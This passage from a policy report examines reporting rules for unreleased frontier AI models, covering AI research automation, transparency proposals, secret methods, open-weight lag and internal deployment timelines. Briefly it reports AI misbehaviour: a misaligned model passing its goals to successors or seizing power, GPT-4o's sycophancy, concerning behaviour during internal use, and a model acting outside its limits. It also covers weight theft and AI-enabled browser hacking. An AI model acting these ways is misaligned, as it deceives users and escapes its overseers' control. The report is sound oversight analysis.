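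Automation also lacks a clear starting point. A company could give the same model a little more of the work each month without training a larger one, releasing anything or having an accident, so a rule triggered by these events would never require a report. Automation could make public forecasts less accurate too. An analyst who extends the trend of the past three years assumes that research will continue at about the same pace, and will be wrong if AI systems have begun to speed it up.

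Someone who thinks public sources are enough can answer that companies constantly talk about automating AI research, so anyone who reads their statements knows that automation is advancing. The America First Policy Institute itself cites OpenAI's stated aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cites Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when its staff produced eight times as much code per person as they had on average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80 per cent of it.

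Published figures do show the general direction, but each company chooses which ones to publish and can stop whenever it likes. The amount of code is also a poor measure of the speed of research. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster while everything else stays the same. A project that used to take 100 days would take 50 days for the other work and about 6 for the programming, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes both the extent of automation and its ultimate effects as uncertain. An official would need to know which parts of the work people still do, how closely they check the rest, and whether the company's models are improving faster as a result.

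Two think tanks want companies to provide this kind of information. The Institute for Progress recommends that companies publicly share what they know about trends and risks in automation, and that Congress require transparency about how they manage the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, to give the federal government a closer view of AI's part in that work (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026).

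In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had set out a similar idea in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Large developers would file confidential reports on automation every quarter and whenever something material changed. The government would publish a yearly summary of the combined results, and could send accredited private examiners into a company if it had cause for concern.

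The extra filings would avoid the long wait between quarterly reports if the rules defined what counted as material. One possible test would be a doubling of the computing power that a company gave to AI systems doing research. Without a definition, a company could treat each month's small increase as too minor to report. Officials would also have to decide how to respond, because a threefold increase in the speed of a company's research has no obvious remedy, unlike a software flaw. They could test the company's models more often or bring forward work on defences, and Barnett would want them to consider restricting the research itself.

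President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering what companies should report. Trump set it up on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton's central priority is how companies report incidents, and the group is considering whether to make such reports compulsory. One case he mentioned involved Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. A duty to report incidents would cover events like that but not AI R&D automation, because a company can hand most of its research over to its models without anything going wrong.

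## The case for making research and models public instead

If companies had to report incidents to Clayton's group, the news might reach nobody outside a government office. Some people who worry about undisclosed models think more people should know. They agree with critics of reporting rules that open publication gives the best warning, because many people read it and any of them may notice what an official would miss. They also agree with supporters of the rules that companies now keep too much to themselves. So they want governments to make companies more open rather than rely on confidential reports.

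AI companies have become less open. Stanford University (2025) reported that they averaged 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, down significantly from the year before. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) gives two examples. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, asks companies to tell the public about new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that people have more time to prepare.

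### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal comes from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group that earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each can check that the other complies. Under a policy called *total research transparency*, frontier developers would make nearly all their research public at once, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. They would keep secret the weights (a model's trained parameters), much of the training data and some of the training settings.

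Companies would do their research in special data centres, which both governments would monitor. One database, which nobody could look inside, would hold the weights and other locked material. An open database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out as they work. Anyone could request material from the open database, or have an AI search it and write a summary. A copy of anything that left the data centre would go into a free public archive. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the centre and run experiments on half-trained models, as the company's researchers do.

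To make model weights harder to steal, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. The largest open-weight models fit in about a terabyte, so a thief using the whole channel could get one out in under twelve days. But everyone can inspect the public archive, so the thief would have to disguise the weights. If the thief could hide them in one per cent of the traffic, getting them out would take more than three years.

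*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues against companies publishing the weights themselves, pointing out that removing a finished model's refusals takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. One commenter would still rather have the weights than the code and data, because researchers have more techniques for examining weights.

Total research transparency would give early warning of new methods, which reports under existing rules and proposals mostly leave out. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning as it works. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and start arguing about it before anyone has built the finished system. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this passage, objects that the plan contains no procedure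 for settling such disputes. Without one, everyone could get the warning in time and still fail to agree on a response.

Openness could also reveal things that nobody had thought to ask about. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR questioned companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than English, but not for a detailed description of how the company had trained it. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and once they could talk to others, new considerations came up immediately. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security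 by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

A reporting form has a similar weakness, because companies answer only the questions its designers thought of. But METR depended on the companies' cooperation, whereas an agency with legal powers could demand the blueprints and keep them confidential. The METR employee's experience is therefore a better argument for open-ended access than for publishing everything.

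### What would leak

AI 2040 also describes *filtered transparency*, which is closer to a reporting rule. Researchers and their computers would be inside a guarded boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors. The public would see the auditors' reports once both sides had approved them and removed sensitive passages. A stricter arrangement, *algorithmic security*, would keep the researchers and auditors on site and forbid them to communicate with anyone outside, so the public would learn almost nothing.

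The authors guess, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithms would leak under total research transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. They say they are not security experts and would like people who are to make their own forecasts.

Total transparency, a policy of publishing almost everything, would leak only two-thirds of algorithmic progress because some of that progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay private. Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. If these guesses are right, a government that chose filtered over total transparency would give up a lot of public scrutiny to prevent less than a third of the leaks. But if good security could hold the filtered figure to 20 per cent, total transparency would leak more than three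 times as much.

The authors prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. When the information is confidential, a few officials have to judge it, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies those officials regulate. If it were public, academics and rival companies could check the officials' conclusions. The same criticism applies to the confidential office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed, although its working groups would include some people from outside government and industry.

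### Holding back a model while using it

People can also learn about a model by using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, argues that developers should not delay releasing a model unless they also slow down its development and internal use.

The author is mainly worried about an AI that could seize power, for itself or for a small group. If a company's staff use a model with the wrong goals to build a better one, it may pass those goals on to its successor. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile the public, which might have pressed for action, will have seen only older and weaker models.

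Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months and holds each one back for four months. The public is then always two models behind. If AI speeds up the research to one new model a month, the same delay leaves the public four models behind.

The essay's author thinks that full public release helps reveal what a model can really do and makes society aware of it, and that giving access to a few partners loses most of these benefits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers some support, noting that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use, after the company's 24-hour review. Those users were Anthropic's own staff, so the case shows that use can reveal what a short review misses, but not that those users must be the public. The update that made OpenAI's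 GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please, is a better example. As Transformer recalls, OpenAI's own tests failed to catch the problem. The public noticed it soon after release.

Rules triggered by release may widen the gap. The essay lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which all require developers to do certain work before they put a model on the market. A company can postpone some of this work by keeping the model internal, and the release requirements do nothing to slow its internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly criticizes relying on tests before release, which do little about the risk that someone will steal a model the company is already using.

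The essay's author is "far from confident" that such policies do more harm than good. The delay they cause may be short, since frontier developers can use the system cards they normally write as California's transparency reports. The state's internal-use risk summaries do not depend on a release. Lawmakers could avoid the problem altogether by making reports due when internal use begins. At least for models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them before using them for that research.

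### Warning defenders before attackers

The essay's author tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for withholding a model. If Anthropic had released it at once, criminals would have had its browser-hacking abilities on the same day as the browsers' makers. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* (2026) describes how the company instead published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before attackers had access.

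The author accepts that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the medium term and thinks delay is likely to be harmful in the long term. More defenders can prepare if the model is public, and society may cope better with a series of small improvements than with one big jump. This argument is more persuasive for hacking than for biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while no government can do the same for people exposed to a new virus. The author also thinks that attackers probably have more of an advantage in biology, and that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much.

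Published research could be dangerous too. One commenter on AI 2040 fears that researchers who can communicate freely will discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on giant computing clusters no longer offer much protection. The plan's main answer is to slow the discovery of new algorithms and track the world's AI chips. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reply on behalf of the team behind the plan gives a chance of about 10 per cent that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about 50 per cent that the agreement between the two countries would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

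The 10 per cent figure assumes that the agreement limits a secret project to about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had beforehand. If a government adopted total research transparency today, without controls on chips, anyone with enough computing power could use the published research. So AI 2040 does not show that openness would be safe by itself.

### Rivals and investment

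Publication also helps competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2040, once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects China to find out what American companies are doing. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a good argument against withholding information from the public to hide it from a state with capable spies. The argument is weaker when the competitors are smaller companies and open-source developers, which probably could not steal the same secrets. The essay on delayed deployment accepts that rivals can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, and says the resulting acceleration is plausibly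 the biggest drawback of release.

A company that must publish every new algorithm has much less reason to pay for one. AI 2040 acknowledges that its plan would "neuter commercial incentives" for new algorithms, and describes this as an advantage because the plan is meant to slow such progress. For a government that wants only early warning, losing those incentives is a major drawback. The METR employee, who likes the idea, admits that it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The employee expects to have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

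Total openness might give less warning in one respect. AI 2040 concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for bad behaviour, if they could not hide the results. A company might be more willing to run those tests if only auditors or officials saw the results.

### Public and confidential disclosure

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, examined how much AI developers tell the public about the effects of their models. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The review covered 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

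They found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common serious incidents and other harms are. Over the past year, the developers with the best practices had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress.

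Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot create trust and accountability. This does not mean that private disclosure gives poor warning, and the report's evidence on warning favours combining it with public disclosure. Developers voluntarily report some security incidents, privately and publicly where appropriate, and the report concludes that this speeds up the detection of threats. Broader harms to users and society often get overlooked. The report covers models already in use, so it does not show how well either kind of disclosure would work for undisclosed models.

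Companies can also publish information about a model without releasing it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* (2026) calls for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, without necessarily making models like Mythos widely available. Companies would still decide who else could use these models, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted access concentrates control over AI.

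A rule could combine a confidential warning with a date for publication. If a company's model broke into a browser, the company might immediately tell a government office and the browser's maker, then tell the public 60 days later. Security researchers often handle ordinary software flaws this way. This would give the maker time to prepare a fix, and neither the company nor the office could keep the matter quiet indefinitely. Sixty days might not be enough to prepare any useful defence against a biological weapon, so in that case the office could disclose that a model was able to help make one but permanently withhold the method.

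## How much frontier research is published, and how fast the rest is reproduced

The objection to reporting rules rests on the claim that companies publish most of what matters, and that the rest either makes little difference or soon appears elsewhere. Researchers have evidence on each part of this claim, but nearly all of it comes from released models.

### From full papers to partial reports

OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the design, the mixture of training text and the amount of computing power used. A rival with enough chips could follow the paper and build something similar. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications.

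The GPT-4 report gave the model's scores on many exams and described the dangers that testers had found, without explaining how to build it. An official preparing for misuse needs to know what a model can do more than how to build it. But OpenAI published the report on the day it released the model, so nobody outside the company could use it to prepare before the release.

Other companies became more secretive too. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that leading AI companies were asking staff to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities, for competitive reasons. Meta was then the exception, because it published its research and let people download its Llama models. It has since become less open.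 The research organisation Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as a model that outsiders can use only through the company's servers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which has produced much of the field's best-known published work, had made publishing research harder. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that generative AI papers the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish.

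A six-month delay in publication can make a paper too late to warn officials, because by then the company may have built the method into a model and started using the model. The delay matters little to scientists, who can still build on the paper when it comes out.

### What the Stanford scores measure

Stanford researchers gave AI developers an average score of 40 out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information that it discloses about its flagship model, so the score does not measure the share of its work that it publishes. Of the 100 kinds, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company decided to release it; and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the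 model and how the company deals with misuse.

Some of this information would help a government prepare, especially the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but much of it would not. For example, a company can earn points by naming the five largest businesses that use its model, or by running a scheme that pays people who find flaws.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes the researchers made in 2025, when they revised the indicators for the first time, raised the standard for several of them and added four companies, two of which tied for last place with 14 points. The index itself also caused part of the earlier rise, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

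Still, some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. The web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six developers that earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

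Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but that outsiders can rarely reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may score well because it has already seen the questions, so officials who rely on published scores may overestimate some models. Confidential reports would have the same problem unless companies had to disclose the overlap in them.

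A company can publish its methods and still score low. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 32. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases this score on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone could download and whose training method DeepSeek had described in a paper. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, with a model far less capable than those at the frontier. For early warning of new methods, DeepSeek's disclosures were more useful than IBM's.

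### Why counting papers does not help

Stanford's other yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compiles figures on publications, notable models and computing power, among other things, but does not score companies. It reports that the number of AI publications kept growing in 2025, but that the most capable systems were the least transparent. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of that year's notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of one of the report's chapters, OpenAI and others no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of the largest systems.

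These findings are compatible, because a count of papers doesn't measure how much work stays unpublished. Suppose researchers make 1,000 advances one year and publish 800, then make 2,000 the next year and publish 1,000. The number of papers rises by a quarter, while the published share falls from 80 per cent to 50. Nobody can work out the real share, because each company knows only its own unpublished work.

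A count also gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as a paper that raises a benchmark score by half a point. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Weighting papers by citations would still miss unpublished work, which has no citations.

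The figures also don't show delays. If a laboratory starts holding every paper for six months, it will publish fewer papers in the first year and then as many as before. An analyst looking at yearly totals would conclude that openness had recovered, even though every paper would still be coming out six months late.

So publication figures cannot show whether most progress is public. A better approach is to ask how much the secrets affect the models that companies build.

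### What secret methods are worth

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to measure how much of the difference in the models' performance came from computing power, how much from methods that every developer had, and how much from methods that only particular companies had.

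Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the amount of text it had trained on, and then by six. They then fitted this equation, where *y* is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

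The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which the researchers used because scores level off as they approach 100 per cent. The period effect is estimated by comparing models from three successive periods, and it captures improvements that all developers shared. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is a company's tendency to do better or worse than its computing power and the date would predict. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

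The estimate of *b* was 0.789, so ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by about 0.79. Dividing any other effect by *b* and raising ten to the power of the result converts that effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. DeepSeek's developer effect was 0.282, and 10^(0.282/0.789) is about 2.3, so DeepSeek did as well as a typical small developer would have with 2.3 times as much compute. For Microsoft, which specialised in small models, the figure was about 60.

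Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They based this on a breakdown of the scores of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The share due to compute was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. Between the two models, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

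| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Methods particular to the developer | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The negative figure arises because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

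The result was different away from the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score at least 15 per cent, a modest standard. The compute needed fell about 50-fold among the major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared methods and company secrets contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Even within one company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others.

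The frontier result supports the objection to reporting rules. If compute drives progress at the frontier, an analyst who tracks data centres and chip purchases can roughly predict how good the next models will be without knowing anybody's secrets. The other result fits the objection less well, because secret methods seem to matter most for making an existing ability cheap, which affects when criminals or small groups could afford it. Mertens and colleagues conclude that because part of the gain is proprietary, technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

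### What the study cannot show

The frontier figure is based on very few models, and for most large proprietary models the researchers had to use compute estimates from an outside website. When they repeated the analysis without those estimates, compute was still the largest factor. But the repeated analysis left out GPT-4.5 and other leading closed models, and the dispute is about those models' secrets.

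The estimates for individual frontier companies are also very uncertain. OpenAI's developer effect was 0.805, equivalent to having about ten times more compute than a small developer, with a standard error of 0.692. If *b* is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a fifth as much compute to more than 500 times as much, so the data are compatible with OpenAI having either no secret advantage or a very large one. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide.

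The developer effect would not capture all of a company's secrets. It is an average over the whole period, so a technique that the company discovered halfway through would be counted partly in the remainder, which made up 47 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. Other secrets would be counted as compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, points out that engineers must keep inventing ways to stop ever larger collections of chips from wasting time. If they succeed, an outsider sees only that the company trained a bigger model, which it might not have managed without the engineering.

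A larger gap is that the researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the computing power such models use while answering. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. When the researchers added these models back, compute was still the biggest factor at the frontier but mattered less. According to an analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The main estimate therefore omits what was probably the most valuable secret of the period.

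Finally, all 809 models in the study were released models, so it will underestimate a company's advantage if that company keeps its most efficient models for its own staff. A broad exam such as MMLU-Pro also does not measure whether a model can break into a browser. The study is good evidence that secret methods did not drive most of the general improvement in released models up to early 2025, but it gives a government little evidence of what any particular hidden model can do.

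### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Even a valuable secret may not stay secret for long. Epoch AI measures how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the best models of any kind. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It tracked the best score of any model and the best open-weight score over time, and measured how much later the open-weight score reached the same level. The lag varied a good deal. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while, but no open-weight model matched GPT-4 until DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months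 after GPT-4 came out.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months since the start of the year. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To test this, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They used a generous standard, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required its score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

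The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that closed models are increasing their lead, because the method changed and the earlier interval was wide. No one can know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead until an open model catches up with it.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Leading closed companies also do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that the index tests models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. The newsletter puts the gap at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

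The lag looks longer than the general average for hacking, the ability that has most alarmed governments in 2026. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it appeared, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

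The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI both suggest that models anyone can download reach a given level of hacking ability about half a year after a company first releases a model with that ability, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 29 October, 205 days later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw was.

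If a browser's maker treated the two abilities as equally urgent, though, it would have had about 205 days from the public announcement until anyone could download a model that could carry out such attacks. A confidential report on the day internal use began would have added 42 days, or about a fifth. Those 42 days would matter far more if the danger came from the company's own model, because someone had stolen it or it had acted outside its limits. They might then be the only time available to prepare, since the wait for a downloadable model would no longer help.

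The lag is also a poor guide to how quickly rivals would match an undisclosed model. Rivals catch up quickly partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation and expensive human-written data explain much of the recent improvement in language models. Outsiders cannot distil an undisclosed model, and they may not know that its capabilities are possible. Epoch AI measures the lag from a model's release, so it also excludes any time the company spent using the model before then.

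### From a rumour to a published recipe

OpenAI's work on reasoning models shows how these delays add up, and what somebody who read everything could have known at each stage.

Several ingredients were public from the start. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their steps. The same year, researchers at Stanford and Google published a method called STaR, in which a model generates explanations and trains on the ones that led to correct answers. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which described training a separate model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, and released 800,000 human judgements of such steps. By the middle of 2023 a good analyst could have concluded that OpenAI was trying to make models reason and had made progress in mathematics, but nothing published showed how well the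 approach would work.

In November 2023, in the week that OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a powerful discovery. Some at the company thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough. It could reportedly solve math problems at the level of schoolchildren, which did not seem very alarming, and Reuters could not verify the claims. Readers knew that something had excited people inside the company but could not judge whether those people were right.

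In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new code name, Strawberry, and aimed to improve the reasoning of OpenAI's models. One source compared it to STaR, so a careful reader could now connect the rumour to a published method, but would still not know the results.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 295 days after the first Reuters report. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On a difficult American mathematics competition, o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the detailed training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning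 from users so that rivals could not copy it.

Competitors now knew that the approach worked, so they knew where to spend their effort. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights and a paper that described the training.

The method was simple. DeepSeek took its existing model, V3, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for setting out its work in the right format, and nobody graded the individual steps. Through this training alone, its score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent. DeepSeek then added some worked examples and further rounds of training to make the answers more readable, and the finished model roughly matched o1. The company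 withheld its training data and code, which partly explains its low transparency score.

*How far behind are open models?* calculates the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months (130 days), close to Epoch AI's general average. It also warns that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky, which can make closed models look further ahead if more of them take the test. The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting date. The 4.3 months run from the day OpenAI chose to reveal its model, but a public recipe appeared 425 days after the first press report in November 2023. The longer figure somewhat overstates the delay, because OpenAI did not have a finished method at the time of that report.

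A report during the 295 days before o1-preview would have given officials an account from the company instead of a rumour. But the company might have reported only that a promising method had solved some school mathematics, and it is hard to see what a government would have done with that. By the summer of 2024 OpenAI presumably had much stronger results, and officials could have learned from a report then that published forecasts, which assumed ordinary training, were about to become too low. A reporting rule based on the computation used to train each model might not have required that report. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI trained even GPT-5, released almost a year after o1-preview, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below the usual threshold of 10^26.

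### Public and still a surprise

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published the R1 paper, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors had suddenly begun to worry that developers could build excellent models with far fewer chips, a concern that had little to do with secrecy.

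Most of what worried investors was already public. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, and had previewed the model that November. The cost figure that newspapers repeated the weekend before the crash, less than $6 million for the final training run of V3, came from a technical report DeepSeek had posted in late December, about a month earlier.

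Investors may not have read these papers, or they may have thought them unimportant until that weekend, when DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in the American iPhone store and was widely discussed. Prices are consistent with either explanation. In both cases, people with a great deal of money at stake failed to act on freely available information. A government office with a small staff would probably not do much better without people whose job was to read such papers and explain why they mattered.

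An American reporting rule would not have given officials in Washington warning of R1. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Epoch AI estimates that a later version of R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, one twenty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold. The officials could have been warned only by someone who had been reading DeepSeek's papers.

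## How long new models are used inside companies before the public knows

An official who read every DeepSeek paper would learn nothing about models that American companies had trained but not yet announced. The longer companies use such models before anyone outside hears of them, the more warning a report could give.

The *disclosure delay* is the time from a company's first internal use of a model until the public learns that the model exists. The *access delay* is the time from that first use until the public can use the model. Suppose a company announces a model 40 days after its staff start using it, and puts it on sale after 120 days. A report filed on the first day of internal use would reach officials 40 days before the announcement. The 80 days between the announcement and the sale don't count as time gained, because officials could have read the announcement.

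Neither delay has a clear starting point. Kwon and Casper warn that the boundary between research and deployment is blurred, and a model can do useful work for its developer while it is still being trained. They define internal deployment as making a model available only to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and would count any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code, even if customers can use the same model. It reserves the term *unreleased models* for models that outsiders cannot use or can barely use. Both delays concern only unreleased models.

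### Five models and their dates

| Model | End of training or first internal use | First public mention | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Main training ended about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 officially, after many rumours | 7 February 2023, unnamed, inside Microsoft's Bing | 14 March 2023 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | 2 February 2025, inside the deep research tool | 16 April 2025 |
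| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; not by 28 August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In use from 24 February 2026 | By 27 March 2026, through a leak | 7 April 2026, to about 50 partners | None by late June 2026 |
| Model behind the October 2026 mathematics manuscripts (OpenAI) | In training from 28 August 2026, in use by 1 September | 8 September 2026 | Unknown | None by 24 November 2026 |

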